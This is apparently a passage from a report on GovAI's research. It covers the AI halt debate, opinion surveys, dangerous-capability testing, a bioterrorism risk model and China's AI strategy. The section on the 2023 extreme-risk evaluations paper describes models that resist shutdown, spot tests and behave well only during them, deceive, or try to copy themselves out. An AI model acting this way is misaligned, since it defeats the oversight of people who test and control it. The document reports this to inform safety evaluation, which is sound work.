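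He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, give the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train an AI system until it performs well rather than writing its goals by hand, so they cannot be sure what it will aim for in situations unlike its training. A system far more capable than people could pursue the wrong goals and would have reason to prevent anyone from correcting it. Engineers in other fields learn from disasters, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop superhuman AI development everywhere.

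Anyone who accepts this will find GovAI's advice inadequate. Its researchers help companies write safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a model needs if it has certain abilities, and they propose audits and regulators to check them. In his early 2026 note, Garfinkel asked how decision-makers could both protect the public and get valuable AI systems built quickly and adopted widely. In MIRI's view, building them quickly is the danger. A well-written safety policy could even do harm by persuading officials that a company has the problem under control.

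The best reply to MIRI in GovAI's literature is Dafoe's case for a broad portfolio. He accepted that superintelligence could threaten human existence but thought that AI might also develop as many separate systems, or as a general-purpose technology like electricity. The danger might then be one of the other catastrophes in his 2018 agenda, such as war or dictatorship, which a halt designed to stop a single runaway system might not prevent. He also wrote that the more a person expects superintelligence to arise soon through rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the leading developers and on safety. The disagreement with MIRI is therefore largely about which future is likely.

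The disagreement over a halt is also about what governments can do. Dafoe cites Toby Ord, now on GovAI's board, who estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Many people would support a halt at odds far below 1 in 10. Someone who accepts Ord's figure and still prefers gradual rules must believe that rules can lower the risk, or that a halt would fail because some country would refuse or cheat. Even a halt would need ways to find large training runs and check compliance, which GovAI studies. Advocates of a halt can answer that there is no time to develop these unless AI development stops first.

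In September 2026 the heads of AI companies joined the debate over the pace of AI development. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same.

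These calls make GovAI's position harder to defend in one respect, because an adviser can no longer treat the speed of development as fixed when some of the people who set it say it should be slower. But the actual commitments were closer to GovAI's advice than to MIRI's. GovAI researchers had already published a proposal for outside reviews of companies' safety policies, and neither company promised to stop building more capable models. Advocates of a halt can take the calls as a sign that the danger is now taken seriously, but not as support for a halt.

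### What would settle the arguments

Critics of licensing, which GovAI researchers have explored, say it would favour large developers because few others could meet the conditions. Critics also say that GovAI is too close to AI companies to judge them, since its founder works at one and many of its alumni work at others.

Whether supporters or critics are right depends first on how well anyone knows the dangers of AI, because an institute can waste attention by overestimating them or give false comfort by underestimating them. If the dangers are serious, it also depends on whether the rules that GovAI's researchers propose would reduce them or mainly produce paperwork. The other questions are whether the institute can fairly judge companies that employ its researchers' friends and former colleagues, and whether its advice has changed any decisions.

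## Surveys of the public, officials and machine learning researchers

Allan Dafoe took the probabilities in his 2018 research agenda from a survey of AI researchers, and surveys have been part of GovAI's work ever since. The institute has surveyed the American public, a second sample of researchers and several groups of officials. Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, who ran most of the early surveys, pointed out that public opinion had shaped American debates about immigration, trade and climate change but few discussions of AI. They expected the public to gain influence.

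### The American public in 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm YouGov ran online from 6 to 14 June 2018. YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 who together resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their answers to correct the remaining differences, including how people had voted in 2016. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and people who answer online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education.

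Respondents first read a definition of AI as "computer systems that perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence", along with five current uses picked at random from a list of 14. When Zhang and Dafoe then asked how much they supported or opposed the development of AI, 41 per cent were in favour, 22 per cent were against, 28 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent did not know. Support was much higher among college graduates (57 per cent) than among people with no more than a high school education (29 per cent). It was also higher among men than women, and rose with income. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less enthusiastic.

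The examples may have raised support, since they included translation, disease diagnosis and spam filters but no weapons and no systems that decide who gets a loan or a job. In other polls from the time, enthusiasm for AI varied widely with the question asked. In a 2017 poll by Morning Consult, 51 per cent supported continuing AI research and 31 per cent opposed it. In a Gallup poll published in 2018, 77 per cent expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on people's lives over ten years and the other 23 per cent expected a negative one, leaving no neutral answers.

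Americans were less sure about high-level machine intelligence, which Zhang and Dafoe defined as machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. About 31 per cent supported developing it and 27 per cent opposed it. In the long run, 34 per cent expected it to harm humanity, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", while about 27 per cent expected it to do good.

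The most quoted result is that 82 per cent agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", while 6 per cent disagreed. The question came from a 2017 European Union survey, in which 88 per cent agreed. To test whether the name of the technology mattered, Zhang and Dafoe asked a third of the sample about AI, a third about robots and a third about both, and the answers hardly differed. They did not test the phrase "careful management", which could mean anything from a company's own checks to a strict law. The question also mentions no drawbacks to such management, so it is hard to see why anyone would disagree.

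### Whom people trust

Americans had little confidence in anyone who might manage AI. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the American military to develop AI in the public interest. About two in five trusted "tech companies" to manage its development and use, but only a third trusted Google, and just over a quarter trusted the federal government. MIT Technology Review summed up the report in the headline *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it*. The second half of the headline is close to the data, but the first half goes further than the question about careful management, which did not mention regulation.

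The next survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), put similar questions to machine learning researchers. In September and October 2019, the team emailed researchers who had papers at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, and people who had answered an earlier survey of researchers in 2016. As an incentive, one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey.

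The machine learning researchers rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, from 0 for no trust to 3 for a great deal. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the European Union scored 1.98. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored higher than other companies, while Facebook scored lowest among American companies, as it had with the public. The researchers and the public disagreed most about international bodies and the military. Researchers gave the United Nations 1.74, compared with 1.06 from the public. Researchers working in the United States gave its military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the public.

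These results matter for the kind of advice GovAI gives, because the organisations that researchers trusted most had little power over AI, and the public trusted the UN much less than researchers did. However, the two surveys did not use exactly the same question. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public separately about developing and managing AI, and the later comparison sometimes averages the two answers.

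### Military work and open publication

Of the researchers surveyed, 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and a quarter said they would speak out publicly.

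These figures probably overstate how many people would resign, because threatening to do so in a survey has no consequences. Still, there was a recent precedent for protest. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse images, and Google did not renew its contract. Of the researchers surveyed, 59 per cent supported Google's decision and 9 per cent opposed it.

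Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues also asked about openness, which Dafoe's agenda had treated as a possible danger. Earlier in 2019 OpenAI had held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. The survey described "pre-publication review" as a serious discussion of the ethical effects of research before it is published, and 59 per cent of the researchers agreed that research institutions should practise it. Still, some 84 per cent thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, while only 22 per cent thought the same of the trained model.

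Non-response could have changed these results a great deal. The survey team compared respondents with non-respondents and found that those who answered had somewhat fewer influential papers and were more likely to work at universities. The team saw no worrying bias, but it could compare only personal and career details, such as gender and workplace, not opinions. People who care about AI ethics are presumably more willing to spend 17 minutes on a survey about it. If 59 per cent of the 17 per cent who answered favour review, support among everyone contacted could in principle lie anywhere between about 10 and 93 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but the usual margin of error does not include this uncertainty.

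The wording of one question also changed between surveys. In 2019, 68 per cent of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 47 per cent in 2016. The 2016 survey had defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks, and its examples included research on existential risk. The 2019 survey defined it as work to make systems robust, trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, goals few engineers would oppose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the change in definition may explain the rise.

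### When would machines match people?

The 2019 survey also led to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The paper gives the response rate as 20 per cent, apparently because it counts only the 2,652 conference authors and not the people from 2016. Only 296 responses could be used for the forecasts, mostly because the other respondents had skipped those questions. The table shows when each group's combined forecast reached a 50 per cent probability.

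| Group | Year of survey | What machines would have to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2058 |
| American public | 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than a typical person | 2026 |
| AI researchers | 2019 | More than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, better than a typical paid worker | 2060 |

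The public expected such machines to arrive more than thirty years earlier than the researchers did. Differences in definition explain little of this gap, since the public and the researchers surveyed in 2019 were given nearly the same one. The 2019 definition is much easier to meet than the one from 2016, so the researchers' predicted date should have moved closer, but it moved two years further away. Researchers may have become more pessimistic, or they may have answered as if asked about human-level AI in general, paying little attention to the details of the definition.

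Some evidence supports the first explanation. Forty-nine people answered the harder question in both surveys, and their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could be due to chance.

The form of the question also mattered. Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the number of years gave much shorter timelines than those who were given fixed years and asked how likely the machines were to exist by then. The paper reports the difference as 57 per cent, but that is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. The timelines were actually about 43 per cent shorter, a reduction of 17 years for an expert who would otherwise have answered 40. None of the paper's regression results would survive a strict correction for the number of factors tested, but the 2016 survey had found the same effect.

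Forecasts for particular milestones, by contrast, moved earlier. Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave earlier dates than those surveyed in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the later survey required someone to have achieved the milestone publicly and the earlier one required only that it be feasible. Their forecast for an AI that writes a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and their forecast for proving theorems fit for a leading mathematics journal moved about 12 years earlier. AI has since improved greatly at mathematics, so that revision was in the right direction. But researchers who expected the milestones early did not tend to expect human-level AI early, which suggests that the long-range dates came more from a general impression than from reasoning about the smaller steps.

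AI had reached two of the 2016 survey's milestones by January 2022, both earlier than researchers had expected. They had given AI even odds of beating top professional poker players by mid-2021, and a program by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University did so in 2019. They had expected AI to beat the human benchmark on Atari games by late 2033, but DeepMind announced that it had done so in March 2020. Researchers answering the 2019 survey, months before that announcement, still put the date at 2024. But the 2016 group had expected AI to reach about four milestones by January 2022, so they were not simply too cautious. Two events are too few to say much about their accuracy.

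The public gave even odds that machines would do almost all paid tasks better than a typical worker by 2026. Machines have not reached that level in 2026, since many of those tasks are physical, but this does not refute a forecast of even odds. Researchers may have forecast too late a date, since later surveys of AI researchers found shorter timelines.

The public's best-known forecast, a median 54 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, also depends partly on the handling of missing answers. About 13 per cent of respondents gave no forecast, and Zhang and Dafoe assigned each of them the average, 54 per cent. These assigned answers fall in the middle of the ranking, so the reported median is that average. Among respondents who gave a forecast, the median answer was the option for a 40 to 60 per cent chance.

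### How settled the answers are

Many of the people who gave opinions about AI in 2018 did not recognise it in common products. Asked which products use AI, 63 per cent picked virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36 per cent picked Google Search and 36 per cent Facebook's photo tagging. Some of this was inattention, since only 68 per cent of those asked about robotics ticked industrial robots, and people who spent too little or too much time on the survey were more likely to leave boxes empty. A University of Wisconsin–Madison report, *Public Attitudes on AI* (2022), partly attributed Americans' mixed views to unfamiliarity with AI. Zhang (2021) wrote in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as human-like.

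People also tend to choose the middle of a scale when they don't know the answer. Respondents rated the chance that each of 15 disasters, from water crises to harm from AI, would hit at least a tenth of humanity within ten years. Taken literally, their answers mean they expected about eight of the 15 to happen. In *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the survey's web edition, Zhang and Dafoe warned against reading the figures this way, because the middle option was a 40 to 60 per cent chance. They used the same options for the forecast of high-level machine intelligence, so the same warning should apply there.

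An experiment in the survey suggests that some views were firmer. Zhang and Dafoe told all participants that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some then read a nationalist message, others a message about the risk of catastrophic war, and others an appeal to common humanity. Only the warning about war made a clear difference, lowering agreement that America should invest more in military AI from 49 to 46 per cent and raising disagreement from 14 to 20 per cent.

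Support for more military spending was almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China, even though the questions presented the two as a trade-off. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that surveys and campaigns need to explain such trade-offs. The wider patterns look more reliable than any single percentage. In both American and European polls, men, richer people and the better educated were more positive about AI, which probably reflects attitudes to technology that people hold whether or not a poll defines AI for them.

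### Officials and the later work

GovAI's researchers later surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Surveying the same kind of people twice allows a comparison over time, which the 2018 survey could not provide because it was conducted only once.

In 2026 GovAI published a survey of 185 officials. It concluded that most government workers use AI every day for routine tasks, and that doubts about its accuracy and security are holding back wider use. Even if the 185 were a random sample of all officials, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Officials who use AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it, so the finding about daily use applies to the respondents more than to government workers as a whole. The reasons they gave for not using AI more are more likely to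 hold generally, because they come from people who know the tools.

GovAI has also collected other people's surveys. Its AI SHARE database covers more than 200 studies, and its 2025 synthesis, *What does the public think about AI*, focuses on Britain and the United States. The synthesis finds that people generally support careful management, regulation and international governance of AI. Their trust in companies to govern themselves is low to middling, and they often do not trust governments much either. Job losses are among the risks they mention most. The 2018 results on trust and management therefore seem to have held after chatbots arrived, which is better evidence of stable opinion than any one poll. People in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in Western countries, so American answers do not represent world opinion.

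### From opinion to policy

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, reported after the 2026 midterm elections that 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. Four in five Americans, and almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Wiblin wants a slowdown and did not name the pollster, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But because the question about safety rules included the trade-off with slower development, it is a better measure of support for regulation than the 2018 question about careful management.

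In 2018, 41 per cent supported developing AI, and in 2026, 67 per cent thought it was developing too fast. These figures don't show that the public has turned against AI, since a person can support AI and still want it to slow down, and nobody asked about speed in 2018. Measuring any fall in support would require repeating the 2018 question with the same definition and examples.

Broad support has not produced the policy that people say they want. Wiblin described government policy and public opinion on AI as "massively out of sync", with President Trump opposed to any binding regulation. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thought possible. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives, which he thought unlikely at the current level of concern. Politicians can also safely ignore a view that four in five people hold if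 few of them base their vote on it. Wiblin estimated that AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash in 2026.

In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe cited studies in which public trust in institutions strongly influenced the regulation of new technologies. If the same is true of AI, the low confidence that Americans expressed in 2018 could affect which rules governments adopt. In 2019 Dafoe told MIT Technology Review that the lack of consensus in favour of developing advanced AI could make its development seem illegitimate or provoke a political backlash. If Wiblin is right about the midterms, a backlash has begun seven years later. But he thinks it will take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face hacks to win over the president or enough of Congress to override him.

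## Testing models for dangerous capabilities and estimating the risk

GovAI's researchers have also tried to measure the danger of AI more directly than surveys of opinion do, by working out how to test what a model can do and then estimating how much harm could follow. The testing work builds on a paper from May 2023, when few developers tested their models for dangerous capabilities.

### The 2023 paper on extreme risks

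*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that AI developers test their most advanced models for the ability and the tendency to cause enormous harm. Ten of the 21 authors, including Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, and others worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from companies it would apply to. Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung were at GovAI, and others came from several universities and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that was already testing models.

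The paper uses "extreme risk" to mean a risk of something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable political disaster such as a war between states. Existing tests covered bias, false statements and offensive language, and very few dealt with harm on this scale.

A dangerous capability is a model ability that could contribute to severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues list nine: cyberattack, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, detecting whether it is being tested, and spreading copies of itself. Capability evaluations test for these abilities, and alignment evaluations test whether the model tends to use them harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down.

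A simple rule combines the two kinds of test. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if somebody misused it or its goals went wrong. They would then need strong controls against misuse and strong evidence of good alignment before releasing it. The evidence about alignment is harder to get. A chatbot may tell testers that it does not mind being shut down, but this is weak evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown.

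Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to affect four kinds of decision:

- **Training.** Developers would test smaller models before a large training run and test the new model at intervals during it. A worrying result could lead them to delay or pause the run, change their methods or train a weaker model.
- **Release.** Developers would give a model to a few users first and widen access as evidence of safety grew. They would keep testing afterwards, because users find new uses and developers update their models.
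- **Transparency.** Developers would report worrying results to other companies, outside researchers or regulators.
- **Security.** Developers would protect a dangerous model against thieves and disloyal employees, and also against the model's own attempts to get out.

They also described how the tests could fail. Testers can't check for routes to harm they haven't thought of. They can also miss a model's abilities. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its answers. A model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Developers might train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions checks, and good results could make people too confident.

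### What developers did next

Later practice looks much like the paper's plan. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, lists the main successors. In 2024 Mary Phuong, a co-author of the 2023 paper, and her colleagues tested Google's Gemini models for several of the listed capabilities, including persuasion, hacking and self-proliferation. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, an early safety framework, defines catastrophic risk in similar terms, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model.

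The resemblance does not prove that the paper caused the practice. The Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation, work that the paper cites. Shevlane and his co-authors organized a young practice and connected it to decisions. Some of them worked at companies that could adopt it.

By 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several companies had added safeguards when they released new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues also found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes one of the failures that the 2023 paper predicted a practical problem.

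### STREAM and the reporting of tests

Outsiders can judge a developer's conclusions only if they know how it ran the tests. Developers publish results in model reports, which accompany new models, but these often omit basic details. OpenAI, for instance, turned a published set of multiple-choice biology questions into open-ended questions to test its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers need a full description of the change to interpret the score.

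*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. The team came from GovAI, Stanford, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Luca Righetti of GovAI was the corresponding author.

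The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. A report should state which results would show that a model lacks the capability, which safeguards were active during testing, and how people performed on the same questions. It should also mention notable disagreements about the results and how long the company had to interpret them before release. If a detail could help an attacker, the company can show it to an outside body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement.

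STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could score well by fully describing a poor test, though readers could then see that it was poor. Version 1 covers only sets of questions and tasks for the model, with preliminary guidance on experiments that involve people. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a follow-up from October 2025, compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the criteria. Those reports predate STREAM, so the comparison provides a baseline for judging later ones.

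### From a test result to deaths a year

Officials cannot judge how serious a risk is from a test alone, even a well-reported one. If a model enables one more science graduate in ten to make a virus, they still need to estimate how much more likely an epidemic becomes. That takes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how somebody could use a capability to cause harm, with an estimate for each step. Righetti started GovAI's threat modelling team in 2025.

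Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled one threat, an epidemic that an individual or a very small group starts on purpose. He left out governments and larger groups, partly because AI would add less to what skilled people can already do. The model has six inputs:

1. the number of people with the necessary means
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
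3. the share who would avoid being caught or stopped
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths in such an epidemic

Righetti compared the present with a future in which AI passes two thresholds. AI passes the first when a randomised trial finds that it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It passes the second when it helps graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The table gives his main inputs for each group, before and after AI passes both.

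| Group | People | Could make a virus | Not stopped | Would try each year, per million | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with a PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.006 → 0.012 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.002 → 0.034 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

The last column is the product of the others. Righetti's tables label the "not stopped" figures as the share who would be caught, but his totals work only if they are the share who succeed, and elsewhere he calls them a success rate. Adding up the groups gives about 0.008 attacks a year at present and 0.057 with the AI. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20 per cent, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16 to 1.1 per cent. His own results differ slightly because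 he ran simulations that draw each input from a range. They are 0.15 and 1.05 per cent (he rounds the second to 1.0), which means a rise from about one epidemic every 670 years to one a century.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. American disaster planners value a life at about $8.75 million, so the 12,000 additional expected deaths amount to a loss of roughly $100 billion a year.

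Multiplying the 0.9-point rise in risk by Righetti's input of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 22,500 extra deaths a year, but he reports 12,000. His figure is probably lower because his headline results are medians, the middle values of his simulations, while a few enormous epidemics raise the average. "Expected deaths" usually means the average, and in that sense 12,000 is probably too low.

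The ten-point gain among science graduates accounts for only part of the increase. Righetti also assumed that AI would double biologists' success rate, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make attacks more tempting to people without a biology PhD. If only the graduates' laboratory skill changes, the calculation in the table gives a yearly risk of about 0.5 per cent, which is three times the starting figure rather than seven times. The assumptions about other people and their motives are reasonable, but the trial his threshold relies on would not test them.

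Motives are also the hardest input to estimate. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend such an attack. His 90 per cent ranges are 0.15 to 13 per cent a year for the risk with AI and 1,200 to 305,000 for deaths.

These figures assume no new safeguards. Righetti thinks companies could greatly reduce the risk by filtering dangerous requests, removing some material from training data and restricting access to certain models. He compares this with requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. If AI also helped to discover new dangerous viruses, his estimate would rise to 52,000 deaths a year, and he expects this would call for stronger measures.

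### What other forecasters expected

Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the model in spring 2025. Their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. Righetti says these mostly match his own, which is fair given how wide everyone's ranges are. But the reviewers' estimated increase in deaths is half of his, and among the six experts alone the median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. With so few reviewers, one answer can change a median a lot.

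The reviewers had also read Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably drew their estimates towards his. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a larger study with the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, for 2028 and for different AI capabilities and safeguards.

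The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached several capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The question covers more attackers than Righetti's, since it includes any epidemic that people cause, but it requires more deaths. Both studies nevertheless found that AI could multiply a small risk, by five in this study and by seven in Righetti's.

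According to GovAI, language models had already crossed thresholds that the experts did not expect until after 2030. If the models met all of the study's conditions, the risk would already be 1.5 per cent by the experts' own figures. That figure may be too high, because experts who expected a capability after 2030 and were asked to imagine it by 2028 may have raised their estimates after picturing a world in which all of AI had advanced much faster. The experts were poor judges of how fast AI would improve, but that is weaker evidence of how well they judge terrorists.

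### A laboratory trial with novices

Sceptics had long argued that good answers from a chatbot do not amount to a weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a paper from December 2024, concluded that the available evidence did not show that public language models meaningfully raised the risk of someone planning and carrying out an attack beyond the risk from internet access alone. An attacker also needs more than information. Righetti's model accounts for this by multiplying several separate obstacles together, but the gain in laboratory skill is an assumption in the model.

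*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured that gain in a real laboratory. Righetti, by then listed under METR, was one of its two senior authors. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Each person was randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

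The preregistered main measure was completion of all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so language models gave no measurable advantage on this measure. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant among all participants.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the chance of success or raised it considerably. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

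There was no significant difference between the groups, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks, and the team had planned for higher rates. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

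The trial is more informative about large effects. The top of the statistical range for the main measure is 2.6 times the internet group's rate, or about 17 per cent, a gain of just over ten points. Righetti's threshold is a gain of ten points, so the models of mid-2025 would have reached it only if the true effect was at the very top of that range. The trial was also easier in some ways than his threshold requires, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. But most participants were still undergraduates, and they had eight weeks instead of three months.

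The trial gives no information about how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they would be caught or how far a virus would spread. The forecasts cover all of these steps, but rely mostly on judgement rather than measurement. Laboratory skill is the only input to the risk estimate that both cover, and there the trial should count for more.

The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked people to predict the trial's outcome. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters came closer than experts in biosecurity or virology. Most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak after seeing the result. They also thought that if a later trial found AI made success five times as likely, the risk of an outbreak would only double. That fits Righetti's model, in which other obstacles remain even if laboratory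 skill improves.

### What newer models change

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. Their last participant finished in August 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since. Any trial of this kind has the same problem, because recruiting people, running an eight-week experiment and analysing the results takes longer than the time between model releases.

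How much newer models would help depends on what held the novices back. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most technical design, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. Lack of practice may also have held participants back, since they had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills that people learn by watching and doing, which a model that reasons better will not necessarily teach better.

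Experts convened in January by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a growing gap between what anyone can demonstrate about models and what the newest systems can do in practice. They attributed part of the gap to biology itself, where data are uncertain and hands-on knowledge is hard to measure. Repeating the trial with current models, more participants and longer training would reduce the uncertainty about laboratory skill, but Righetti expects it to be harder to improve the estimate of how many people would make an attempt. He thinks government agencies with access to private information have the best chance of improving that estimate.

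## Early research on China's AI strategy and capabilities

In March 2018, GovAI researcher Jeffrey Ding published a study of China's AI strategy. Several prominent people in technology and defence were warning at the time that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) estimated that China's AI capabilities were about half those of the United States.

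### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. That November Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, described the plan at a conference held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said, adding that the Chinese would be better than the Americans by 2025 and would dominate the AI industries by 2030. The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented the plan's timeline as Schmidt's own forecast.

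Schmidt's own forecast was milder. In the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he attributes the dates to the Chinese government. When an audience member asked about the next five years, he expected America to keep its lead and thought China might possibly reach about the same level by the end of that period. He had also overstated China's plan, which in Ding's translation aimed for the country to be "in line" with the most advanced countries by 2020 and to reach a "world-leading" level in only some fields by 2025.

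Others thought China had already caught up. According to a caption in the World Economic Forum's *The US is losing to China in the AI race* (2017), the United States was "already behind China in AI research". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* noted that Chinese programmers routinely won international machine learning contests. Kania (2017) was more cautious in *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS study of the Chinese military. She wrote that China still lagged in cutting-edge research and was short of skilled people but might equal or surpass the United States, and that the US military should treat China's as a "true peer competitor".

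Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, made the fullest case for China's strength in AI in his book *AI Superpowers*, published a few months after Ding's study. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said that the important algorithms were already well known, that success now depended on speed, execution, capital and data, and that China had an edge in each. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, he thought China could surpass the US in AI sophistication in as little as two years.

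### What Ding found in the Chinese sources

Ding worked from Chinese government plans, market research and a book by researchers at the internet company Tencent and a state research academy, translating passages himself. Some English reports had described the State Council's targets as market sizes. Ding read them as targets for gross output, which counts an industry's sales to other industries as well as to final customers. One Chinese estimate put the core AI industry's output at about 15 billion yuan in 2017. To reach the 2020 target of 150 billion, output would have had to more than double every year, so the target was more a sign of ambition than a forecast.

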